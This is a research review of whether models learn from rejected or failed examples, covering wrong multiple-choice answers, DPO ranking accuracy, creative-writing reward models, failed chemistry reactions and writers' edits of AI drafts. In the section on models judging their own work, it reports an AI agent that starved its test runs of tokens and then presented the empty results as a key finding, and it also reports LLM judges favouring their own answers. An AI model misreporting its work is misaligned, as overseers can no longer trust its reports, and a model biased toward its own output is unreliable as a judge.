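Ranking a model's answers improves its output only if the model sometimes writes a good one. Suppose a model writes a good answer one time in five, and a judge picks the better of two attempts. At least one attempt is good in 36% of cases, so a perfect judge would raise the success rate from 20% to 36%. A judge that picks correctly 54% of the time when only one attempt is good would raise it to just 21%.

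Better writing doesn't prove better judgement either. A model can improve by imitating an editor's revisions without seeing what the editor rejected. It can also learn which way to change its writing without learning a standard for judging it, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings.

### Recognising wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured what wrong answers add to right ones. They trained two versions of the same model by ordinary SFT. One learned to imitate right answers to multiple-choice questions and the other learned to imitate wrong ones. To answer a new question, their program scores each option by subtracting one log-probability from the other:

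score = log P_right(answer | question) − log P_wrong(answer | question)

It then picks the option with the highest score. This is a likelihood-ratio model, since subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities. One of the questions is "What can a flower become?" With invented numbers, two of the options might score as follows:

| Option | Log-probability, right-answer model | Log-probability, wrong-answer model | Score |
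| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fruit | −2.0 | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| A leaf | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The right-answer model alone would rank the leaf first. The wrong-answer model assigns the leaf an even higher probability, and subtracting its scores leaves the fruit ahead.

The tests were ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. These are the percentages of correct answers:

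| Model and test | Before | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC, most of the improvement came suddenly, when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128. That increase added nearly 15 points, or about 0.23 points per example, while each doubling of the right answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that a wrong answer helped about ten times as much as a right one during this phase.

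That ratio probably overstates how much the wrong answers helped. Before training, the wrong-answer model is identical to the original model, so subtracting it cancels much of what the original model had learned. In a variant that used no right answers, every option's score would start at zero. Some of the sudden jump may therefore come from the method recovering accuracy that it had itself removed. The final scores are a fairer comparison. With all 6,615 training questions, right answers added 6 points for Mistral and wrong answers added another 15, which is still more than twice as much. The variant without right answers also ended up well ahead of ordinary SFT.

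Wrong answers helped most when they were near-misses. In the main experiment, Hamdan and Yuret took each wrong answer from the other options for the same question, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound. In another version, they used wrong answers to different ARC questions ("reduce the energy requirements"), and in a third they used text from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). Accuracy was 66% with right answers alone. It rose to about 70% even with the unrelated text, and to 81% with near-misses.

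These comparisons help rule out the possibility that a model learns only to spot a style that wrong options might share, without considering the question. Wrong answers borrowed from other ARC questions have the same style but were less useful than near-misses, so the match between question and answer must matter. The HellaSwag results are less secure. A language model wrote that test's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the wrong-answer model may partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. Showing both models the endings without the descriptions would reveal how much.

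A few hundred wrong answers can't supply many missing facts about other questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the original model had already learned most of the answers but assigned too much probability to plausible alternatives. Training on right answers raised the probability of right answers but did not much lower that of plausible wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers distinguished sharply between the two, assigning less probability to right answers even though its fine-tuning had never included one.

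The advantage of near-misses seems to contradict Cai and colleagues, who got better results with the failures of much smaller models. But they were training the model that writes the programs, so penalizing a near-miss also penalized any sound code in it. Here the wrong answers go into a separate model, and the subtraction mostly cancels out whatever they share with the right answers.

Keeping the two models separate also limits what the experiment shows. The pair can't easily write text, so all the tests supplied the possible answers. On its own, the wrong-answer model has become worse at answering questions. The wrong answers helped the pair recognize correct answers because the program subtracted that model's scores, and they might not help a model that has to write its own answer.

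### Ranking accuracy

Preference pairs seem a more natural way to teach judgement, since each one records which of two responses was preferred. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested whether models trained on such pairs give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. A model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which it does so.

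Most of the models Chen and colleagues tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models that had been through preference training, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored between 40% and 42%. Length partly explains scores below 50%, because chosen responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers a text's probability. Adjusted for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%. The researchers calculated that, without the adjustment, perfect training would typically have brought the four models to between 93% and 99%.

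DPO falls so far short because it starts from the reference model's ranking. Let c be the logarithm of the rejected response's probability divided by the chosen one's, both under the reference model. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss on that pair is no higher than

−log σ(βc)

The loss starts at 0.69. If the reference model finds the rejected response about 150 times as likely as the chosen one, c is 5, and at β = 0.1 the loss has to fall to 0.47 for the model to rank the pair correctly, which is achievable. But if each response has 200 tokens and the rejected response's tokens are on average 28% more probable, c is 50 and the loss has to fall below 0.007. Chen and colleagues trained three small models with DPO on a public set of preference pairs. In the example they describe most fully, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had corrected fewer than 10% of its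 wrong rankings of pairs in its own training data by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest.

The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. If a chosen response rises in probability from 0.001 to 0.003 and the rejected one falls from 0.010 to 0.006, the model still ranks the pair wrongly. But the ratio of chosen to rejected has risen fivefold. Dividing each probability by its value under the reference model would reveal this preference, much as dividing by a wrong-answer model's probabilities does in Hamdan and Yuret's work. RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, scores DPO models this way.

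The probability a model assigns to a text is also a poor measure of how well it can judge quality. An original sentence is improbable almost by definition, but a model might recognise it as the better one if asked. Low ranking accuracy shows that the preferences did not determine which text the model is more likely to write, though the model may still have learned something about them.

Chen and colleagues tracked the 2.8-billion-parameter model's ranking accuracy during training alongside its win rate, the share of comparisons its answers won with GPT-4 as the judge. At first both rose. As the model moved further from the reference, it kept getting better at ranking other people's responses, but its own answers won less often. The team also fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses alone, which did not significantly raise ranking accuracy.

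The experiment used small, old models and an AI judge. The algebra applies to a DPO model of any size, but the figures may not hold for current models, which are often trained on fresh examples of their own output.

### Creative writing without the obvious errors

Reward models reach about 95% on the parts of RewardBench that have objective answers, where the rejected response may be unsafe, false or off topic. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to build a benchmark without such clues. They had 20 language models write responses to creative tasks, from poems to advertisements, and automatically discarded about 15% for faults such as bad grammar or factual inconsistencies. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one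 point and the texts were similar in length. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

The table shows how often three kinds of judge agreed with the annotators. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The ranges cover each model's English and Chinese averages.

| Judge | Models | Average agreement | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward models that give only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
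| Reward models that write out their reasoning | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |
| General language models asked to choose | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |

At least one of the four models behind the 52.7% average did better than chance, although Ying and colleagues describe the average as indistinguishable from chance. RM-Mistral-7B agreed with the English annotators on 62.6% of 1,200 pairs, while a guessing model would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, so it had plainly learned something about what they liked. The average is also a little unreliable. Another of the four, a reward model for mathematics, has the same English scores as a much larger model, to the decimal, in seven of the eight genres and overall, which is almost certainly a copying error. Leaving out one of the two sets of scores gives an average of 53.5%.

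The abstract reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason before scoring, but that is one model's result in English. The three models average about 65%, and another of the same size and type scored 56.8% in English. General language models with built-in reasoning did no better than those without it, so reasoning probably doesn't explain the 81.8% score.

Since a pair needed only two votes out of three, the annotators may have agreed with the final verdict as little as 67% of the time. The best reward model could already be about as good as a single annotator, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

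Some of the large swings between genres may be due to small samples. One reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%. Nearly all the published scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs, and that one model got two right and the other got nine. A model that guessed would score at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general models agreed with the annotators less than half the time, apparently on the same 23 pairs. These models may share a standard for scripts that differs from the annotators', though 23 pairs is also a small sample.

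Length was less well controlled than the design suggests. The lengths of the chosen English texts had a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones. The difference in length within a pair therefore has a standard deviation of at least 1,209, which means many pairs must differ a good deal. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless describes the 263 pairs it reuses as matched for length. The remaining differences in length could have helped some judges and misled others.

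All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. Rejected writing may also still be able to teach a model to rank, despite the low scores. Most of these models had little or no training on comparisons of creative writing, and *LitBench* (2025) found that such training helps. It trained reward models on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as the measure of quality. These models agreed with the votes significantly more often than the best general model without special training (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 73%).

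Votes measure popularity as well as quality, and they depend on when a story was posted. Pairing stories only by votes and posting time also produced a reward model biased by length. But *LitBench* shows that a model can learn a ranking from chosen and rejected stories even when no checker could determine which is right. Reward models trained on writers' own edits are a closer test of learning from discarded drafts.

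### Judging their own work

Anyone who produces good work has to judge it, if only to decide which attempts to discard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of employees.

An earlier round of the tests included some clear failures of judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so that 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks involving judgement.

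These tests don't show whether training on rejected material improved the models' judgement, worsened it or had no effect. The developers don't publish exactly what they trained these models on, and there are no matching versions trained without rejected examples.

A model may also rank badly because one of the works is its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. It compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the rankings other models gave the same answer, so that a model would not appear biased just because it wrote well. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. Models also favoured answers from related models about as much as their own. The most likely explanation is that similar training gives models similar ideas of a good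 answer, which they apply both when writing and when judging.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models for bias toward their own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

This is a concern for developers who let a model sort its own training data, because the rejected set would mostly reflect the model's preferences. If the model marks its own answer as chosen and a better human answer as rejected, DPO will train it to move further from the human answer.

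### Abilities shown and abilities assumed

Recognising errors is the best supported of the three abilities. When Hamdan and Yuret added wrong answers and kept the right ones the same, accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points in every model and test. This evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and a method that stores the wrong answers in a separate model.

Reward models have learned to rank stories from preference pairs, but it is uncertain how much the particular story rejected in each pair contributed. A good control would train a reward model with each rejected story replaced by a random one from elsewhere in the collection. If that model ranked stories just as well, it would have learned what popular stories look like but would have learned little from the comparisons readers made.

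The penalty experiments of Zhu and colleagues and the per-step comparisons of Setlur and colleagues show that failed attempts can improve the answers a model produces in mathematics, where answers can be checked for correctness. The claim that rejected work teaches a model what good prose is, and so makes it write better, remains an assumption. To test it, a developer could train one copy of a model on an editor's revisions and another on the same revisions paired with their drafts. Both copies would then look for planted errors, choose between unseen drafts and revisions, and write new pieces for people to compare without knowing which copy wrote them.

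## Failed laboratory experiments as training data

Chemistry is well suited to training models on discarded work. Chemists record the ingredients and conditions of their failed reactions but leave most of these failures out of their publications. They can also test what a model has learned by running the reactions it recommends. Models generally predict reactions better when their training data include failures, although few studies separate the effect of the failures from the effect of more varied data.

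Most of the models in this section take a description of a reaction and predict whether it will work or how much product it will give. Unlike language models, they do not learn to imitate their training data, and they use the failures as labelled examples.

### What a record of successes leaves out

Alexander Norquist, a chemist at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, says that a paper on five new compounds could have a hundred reactions behind it but describe only five of them. He compares the failures to the underwater part of an iceberg.

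A model can't learn the boundary between success and failure from those five alone. Suppose a database holds 90 successful reactions with ingredient A and 10 with ingredient B. (The numbers are invented.) Chemists may have tried each ingredient 100 times, in which case A works 90% of the time and B 10%. Or they may have tried A 900 times and B only 10 times, in which case A works 10% of the time and B always does. The database looks the same either way. In symbols, for a choice of ingredients and conditions x,

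P(success | x) = P(x | success) × P(success) / P(x)

Data on successful reactions alone can be used to estimate only P(x | success), the share of successful reactions that used x. Calculating P(success | x), the chance that a reaction using x succeeds, also requires P(success) and P(x), which depend on everything chemists tried, including what failed.

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied crystals that chemists grow using amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. The most popular 17% of amines appeared in 79% of the published structures. The team then ran ten partly random reactions with each of 55 amines. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 others. An amine's popularity did not predict whether it would work, so a model that learned from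 publication counts would mostly learn chemists' habits.

Publication bias also affects language models that learn chemistry from papers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that letting a model search the literature doesn't help, because it can't find results that nobody published. The paper cites simulations by Ding and Li in which language models extended known results but failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to the lack of failures in the training data. This is plausible, but confirming it would require training the same model with and without records of abandoned hypotheses.

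### Four thousand reactions from one laboratory

The best-known early study is *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), by Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues, including Norquist. The team collected data on nearly 4,000 reactions that Norquist's laboratory had run over about ten years. The reactions were intended to grow crystals of vanadium selenites, solids made of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) reports that the team had to transcribe the failures from unpublished notes.

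The researchers described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and trained a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. They used it to choose reaction conditions for 34 organic ingredients that the laboratory had never tried, all similar in structure to ones in the training data. When they ran the reactions, 89% of the model's recommendations succeeded, compared with 78% for experienced chemists.

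The model's choices were hard to explain, so the team approximated them with a decision tree, a kind of flowchart. This led to three new hypotheses about what makes the crystals form. One was that other ingredients, such as sodium, matter when the organic ingredient's electric charge is hard to distort.

The study doesn't isolate what the failures contributed, because the model also differed from the chemists in other ways, including its use of hundreds of calculated properties. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* describes the 78% success rate as that of the researchers' own predictions, so the study probably compared two ways of learning from past failures, the chemists' and the model's.

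A better control would be a second model trained without the failures. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a 2021 conference abstract, comes closer to this. It reports that leaving failed vanadium selenite reactions out of the training data makes models overconfident. But an overconfident model can still rank reactions in the right order, so this doesn't show how much worse a model's recommendations would be without the failures.

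### Failures from a narrow range of choices

Jia and colleagues, including several members of the 2016 team, found that adding failures doesn't correct every bias. They trained one set of models on reactions that chemists had chosen and another on reactions with randomly chosen acidity and quantities. Both datasets included failures and used the same 37 amines. They tested both sets of models on 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines.

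| Training reactions | Number | Accuracy | Share of successful reactions identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by chemists | 467 | 69% | 46% |
| Chosen at random | 370 | 79% | 85% |

Only 41 of the test reactions worked, so a model that always predicted failure would have scored 63%. The model trained on the chemists' choices did little better. The chemists had run almost all their reactions at pH 8, so even their failures gave little information about what happens at other pH levels.

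The test somewhat favoured the model trained on random reactions, because the test reactions were random too. The team then ran reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. Both models had such predictions for two amines, and 16 of 20 reactions worked for the model trained on the chemists' choices, compared with 12 of 20 for the other. For another six amines, only the model trained on random reactions had such predictions, and at least one reaction worked for each amine. Training on the chemists' choices had made the other model predict failure too often.

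### Removing failures from complete records

A cleaner way to measure the value of failures is to remove them from a complete record. Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022) did this in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity* for models that predict a reaction's yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum.

Bisht and colleagues report that they first tried to train models on published results from Reaxys, a commercial database. They took between 37,000 and 190,000 reactions for each of four reaction types but could not train a useful model for any of the four. The average error was at least 15%, compared with roughly 5% for models trained on experiments that varied the conditions systematically.

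The team then deliberately degraded good data by increasing the experimental error, reducing the number of samples or removing negative results, according to the magazine ChemistryViews. Removing negative results did the most harm, and adding experimental error did the least. When the researchers gave the training data the same mix of high and low yields as the literature, the correlation between predicted and actual yields fell from 0.78 to 0.49. The damage was worse with smaller training sets. In one reaction type, almost 45,000 of 75,600 published reactions used the same reagent, and copying that imbalance in the training data raised the prediction error by about 30%.

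Bisht and colleagues also report that a few thousand varied examples greatly improved the predictions, and conclude that a few failures or near-failures can be more useful than 100,000 similar reactions. That conclusion is slightly overstated, since varied examples include successes as well as failures.

More recent work from the same laboratory shows how large the effect can be. In *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026) used high-throughput experiments, in which a laboratory runs many reactions under standard conditions and records every result. They counted any yield above 20% as a success and compared three models: one trained only on successes, one on all the results, and one on the successes plus failures inferred by a program. The table gives the average error in percentage points of yield for two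 of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Successes only | Successes and inferred failures | All results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,955 reactions of one type | 11.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 11,328 reactions chosen for variety | 27.9 | 12.3 | 7.05 |

More than 70% of the reactions in the second dataset were failures. A model trained only on yields of 20% or more will rarely predict a lower one, so its predictions for most of these reactions are badly wrong.

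The models trained only on successes also had less data, 37% of the labelled results in the first dataset and 22% in the second. A fairer control would train a model on the same number of results, drawn at random from successes and failures. But the inferred failures closed 61% and 75% of the gap in these two datasets without any new measurements, which suggests that lack of data was not the main problem. In the other two datasets, they closed 47% and 33%.

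The program infers failures in four steps:

1. It hides some known successes, called spies, in a pool of reactions whose results it doesn't know.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the remaining successes from the pool.
3. It sets a threshold that most of the spies score above (95% of them, for example).
4. It treats everything in the pool below the threshold as a failure and ignores the rest.

In the first dataset, 91% of the reactions it marked as failures had failed, and it found 66% of the failures in the pool.

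A model can therefore recover part of the boundary without any recorded failures, provided that it also knows which other reactions are possible and that the reported successes are a fair sample of all successes. In that case, the classifier's score is proportional to the chance that a reaction works:

P(reported | x) = c × P(works | x)

If chemists report 30% of successes for every kind of reaction, a reaction with an 80% chance of working scores 0.24 and one with a 10% chance scores 0.03, so the program still ranks them correctly. Boser and colleagues could keep the reporting rate uniform because they decided which results to hide. The rate probably varies in the published literature, where chemists report far more reactions with popular amines than with equally good unpopular ones. The program could therefore mistake a successful reaction with an unpopular amine for a failure.

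Records from ordinary laboratories are harder to learn from than high-throughput data. *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction* (Bustillo and Rodrigues, 2023) discusses a model that did well on high-throughput experiments but surprisingly badly on a drug company's historical records. Those records presumably included failures, so having failures in the data isn't enough to make a model predict yields well.

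### Penalising failed reactions

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used failed experiments to train a language model that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients, with both written as text. The model had already been trained on 396,145 reactions from US patents. The researchers wanted to improve its predictions for one family of reactions, in which an atom such as bromine attaches to a ring of carbon atoms. The hard part is predicting where on the ring the atom attaches.

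They compared RL with SFT on the successes. In RL, the model proposed products and a reward model trained on successes and failures scored them, so the failures acted as penalties only indirectly. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over five ways of dividing the data.

| Training data | SFT on successes | RL with failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 successes, 748 failures | 54.91% | 58.55% |
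| 220 successes, 748 failures | 68.48% | 63.15% |

With 22 successes, SFT gave no improvement over the starting model, while RL did 3.6 points better, or about six more correct predictions on a test of 164 reactions. With 220 successes, SFT was ahead by more than five points. This fits the earlier finding that a model learns what to avoid from a penalty but is shown the right answer by a success.

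Toniato and colleagues computed these failures, rather than taking them from chemists' records, by moving the bromine or other halogen atom in the correct product to a wrong position. The larger set had 3.4 such failures for every success, and all 748 stayed in the data when the researchers removed 90% of the successes. The reward model may therefore have been trained on most of the wrong positions for a molecule whose right position was hidden, which would let it find the answer partly by elimination. Laboratory notebooks would rarely record so many of the wrong positions.

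The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra data, because the RL model differed in both. The reward model had learned from additional patent reactions, labelled as successes or failures. Training a reward model on the same successes with mismatched failures would show how much the content of the failures mattered.

Bisht and colleagues infer that failures are worth using when there are many of them for each success, and they put the threshold somewhere between 3.4 and 34 failures per success. Two data points can't establish such a rule. Both had the same number of failures, so the threshold could just as well depend on the absolute number of successes.

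The reversal may also have occurred because RL replaced SFT in the controlled experiment instead of following it. On data from real high-throughput experiments, Toniato and colleagues fine-tuned the model on successes first and then added RL. With a tenth of the successes, RL raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the validation data, which the researchers also used to choose settings. On separate test data, counting the model's ten best guesses, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 44.1%. With all the successes, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.1%. The gains were smaller than in the controlled experiment, but RL helped in both cases. Its poor result with 220 successes in the controlled experiment therefore doesn't show that the failures had become useless.

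### An unexpected product or no reaction

Toniato and colleagues distinguish reactions that give an unexpected product from reactions that don't give the intended product and leave the ingredients largely unchanged. They consider unexpected products especially valuable for training a model that predicts products.

Suppose a chemist wants bromine to attach at position 1 of a ring with five free positions. If it attaches at position 3, the model learns the right answer for those ingredients and can rule out the other four positions as the main result. If the intended product doesn't appear, the model learns only that position 1 was wrong under those conditions. The bromine might have attached elsewhere or not reacted at all, and the literature often doesn't make clear which.

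The computed failures are less informative than real unexpected products because they pair the ingredients with a product that does not form and leave out the one that does. They are still more informative than random products, which Toniato and colleagues say teach a model little. Hamdan and Yuret likewise found that near-misses were the most useful wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

For other purposes, reactions that do nothing are the more important failures. *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* (2021) notes that models trained without such examples tend to predict a chemical change even when none would occur. A chemist needs to know that a reaction may do nothing before deciding whether to spend a week on it.

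The Haverford records grade each reaction from 1 to 4 rather than just pass or fail. A 1 means no solid formed, a 2 means a shapeless solid, a 3 means many tiny crystals, and a 4 means single crystals big enough to analyse. A model could learn from these grades that a reaction graded 3 came close to succeeding, which it couldn't learn from the label "failed".

Some reactions are recorded as failures because of experimental error. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* points out that high-throughput experiments use such small volumes that slight dispensing errors can change the yield, especially under marginal conditions. Reactions under these conditions are the closest to the boundary between success and failure, where a wrong label most distorts what a model learns.

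### From yields to matters of taste

The argument about missing failures also applies outside chemistry. A model trained only on published novels can't distinguish kinds of novel that are rare because they usually fail from kinds that are rare because few people write them. The lesson from Jia and colleagues should apply too, since rejected manuscripts would show only what happened to the kinds of book that writers attempted and submitted.

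The measured improvements are harder to transfer to writing. Crystal size and yield don't depend on who measures them, and in Jia and colleagues' experiments the students who graded the crystals didn't know which ingredients were popular. A chemist can test a model's recommended reaction by running it and measuring the result, but a model's preference for one paragraph over another can only be compared with people's opinions, which vary. Chemists also record many of the likely causes of a failure, such as acidity and temperature, while a rejected draft seldom comes with the reason for its rejection.

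Even in chemistry, researchers have to decide what counts as failure. A reaction with a 15% yield would count as a failure for Boser and colleagues, who set the threshold at 20%, but as a success for Toniato and colleagues, who set it at 1%. Because the datasets include the yields, other researchers can choose a different threshold and retrain the model. Editors rarely record a measurement that would allow this when they reject work.

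## Drafts, edits and outtakes from human creative work

Writers and photographers rarely measure what is wrong with the work they reject, but some leave a record of what they chose instead. Reward models trained on such records agree with professional writers about two-thirds of the time. However, the most informative collection for writing contains professional edits to AI-written text rather than drafts that authors discarded from their own work.

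### Professional edits of AI drafts

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. In a preliminary study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into seven categories.

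The 18 writers made 8,035 edits and categorized each one. They attributed 28% to awkward wording, 20% to poor sentence structure, 18% to unnecessary exposition and 17% to clichés. Purple prose (overwrought writing), missing detail and inconsistent tenses made up most of the rest. The prompt had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but this instruction evidently had limited effect.

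Twelve of the writers later ranked three unlabelled versions of paragraphs they hadn't seen: the AI's original, a writer's edit and an AI's edit. The writer's edit came first in 65% of 600 rankings, and the original came last in 60%. The edits therefore usually improved the text, at least according to other writers with similar training.

Unlike an author's own discards, these drafts were not planned by the writers who repaired them, and many of their faults were typical of AI. The word "unspoken", for example, appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs. A model could learn from these edits to avoid the habits of three language models from 2024 without learning anything about why a novelist drops a chapter.

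### From edits to a reward model

The same team used the edits to train reward models. By then the collection had grown to 1,282 pairs, of which 1,000 went into training. As Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, describe, each pair supplied two kinds of example:

- A comparison, in which the model had to pick the edited paragraph. Each pair appeared in both orders, so position gave no clue.
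- A score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph, based on the editing writer's own ratings before and after the edit.

The best reward model was a version of ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Its training used both comparisons and scores, and didn't involve generating the drafts. The table shows how often it, Pangram (a commercial detector of AI writing) and o3 (a general reasoning model from OpenAI) picked the preferred text in five tests. Guessing would score 50%.

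| Test | Texts compared | Trained on edits | AI detector | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic Mirror | Authors' paragraphs and AI imitations | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 |
| LAMP-test | AI paragraphs before and after editing | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 |
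| LM Arena | AI responses rated by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

The average gives each test equal weight, although the tests range from 144 to 1,959 judgements. Weighted by the number of judgements, the reward model's accuracy is about 70%. Synthetic Mirror also makes the model look better than it is, since the AI detector gets a perfect score on that test without judging quality.

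The reward model beat the detector by 16 points on edited paragraphs, so it learned more than how to spot AI text. But it was no better than o3 at telling award-winning authors from their student imitators, and it was close to chance at predicting the public's preferences. It seems to have learned something fairly specific to the way professional writers repair AI prose.

A more practical test used new drafts on 90 writing tasks. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and replace faulty phrases as the writers had. Each model then produced 20 rewrites of a draft, which the reward model scored. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, the rewrite that scored highest, and one picked at random from the rewrites that scored at least as high as the draft. The average ranks were 1.58 for the highest-scoring rewrite, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the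 draft.

The reward model agreed with the writers in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than one point. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it exceeded three points. The scores are therefore useful for identifying clear improvements, but not for choosing between texts with similar scores.

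This is the best evidence so far that drafts and edits can help a model write better prose, but it doesn't isolate what the drafts contributed. A control that paired each edited paragraph with an unrelated AI draft would show how much the individual corrections mattered.

The edits also taught the reward model little about writing better than an edited AI paragraph. Before comparing language models with leading authors, the team retrained the reward model with 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. The team based these scores on the writers' status rather than on anyone's reading of the paragraphs.

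### One revision, several possible lessons

In one of the edited paragraphs, a narrator and a friend called N. watch Z. get drunk. The writer replaced two sentences with five:

| AI draft | Writer's revision |
| --- | --- |
| "As the night wore on" | "Z. was drinking more and more as the night went on" |
| "Z.'s laughter grew louder" | "He laughed more loudly" |
| "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "His words started to slur, blurring one into the next" |
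| "N. and I exchanged a knowing glance" | "I looked at N., who knew what I was thinking" |
| "our concern simmering beneath the surface" | "We were going to have to take care of him" |

The writer filed the change under poor sentence structure. The pair supports a few conclusions:

- The writer preferred this revision, as a whole, to this draft.
- The revision didn't win by being shorter, since it has 45 words and the draft has 30.
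- Plain wording and short sentences can work well together in a scene like this. The average sentence fell from 15 words to nine.

It leaves other questions open:

- Was the simile about a melody a bad one, or did the writer want no simile there at all?
- Are short sentences better in general, or do they suit a narrator who is watching a friend lose control?
- Did the reader need to be told that Z. was drinking?
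- Is it better to state the narrator's worry outright? The revision does so, although these writers often cut exposition because it spelled out what a reader could infer.

Any one of the five changes, or any combination of them, might explain the preference, which makes 31 possible explanations. A model trained on this pair alone can't determine which is correct. Many pairs would help, but only if the changes occur in different combinations. If writers usually remove a simile and shorten the sentence at the same time, even a thousand pairs could leave it unclear which change explains the preference.

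Applying the changes one at a time would separate their effects. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this with their test paragraphs and found that the reward model's median score rose by 0.2 with each additional edit. But human readers would have to judge the intermediate versions to show which edits people value.

### Reasons missing from the text

Even a label for each edit doesn't fully explain why the writer made it. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and all three objected to a line about "numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". But they changed it in different ways. One called it a cliché and wrote the plainer "The numbers stared back". Another also called it a cliché but wrote a more elaborate image, with the numbers "barreling over one another". The third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it.

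Across the 50 paragraphs, the text that one writer marked overlapped with another's by 57% on average, but by only 23% when the category also had to match. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that two different labels can both be right, because a cliché often tells the reader something obvious. Yet most research on why writers revise gives each edit a single reason, according to the survey *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026).

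A model may benefit from reasons for preferences even if those reasons are guesses. The writers hadn't explained their overall preferences, so the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write explanations, guided by a few examples from two professionals. Adding these explanations to a Llama reward model's training raised its average accuracy on the five tests from 57.6% to 70.2%. More than half of that increase came from Art or Artifice, the smallest test. On the edited paragraphs, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 74.9%.

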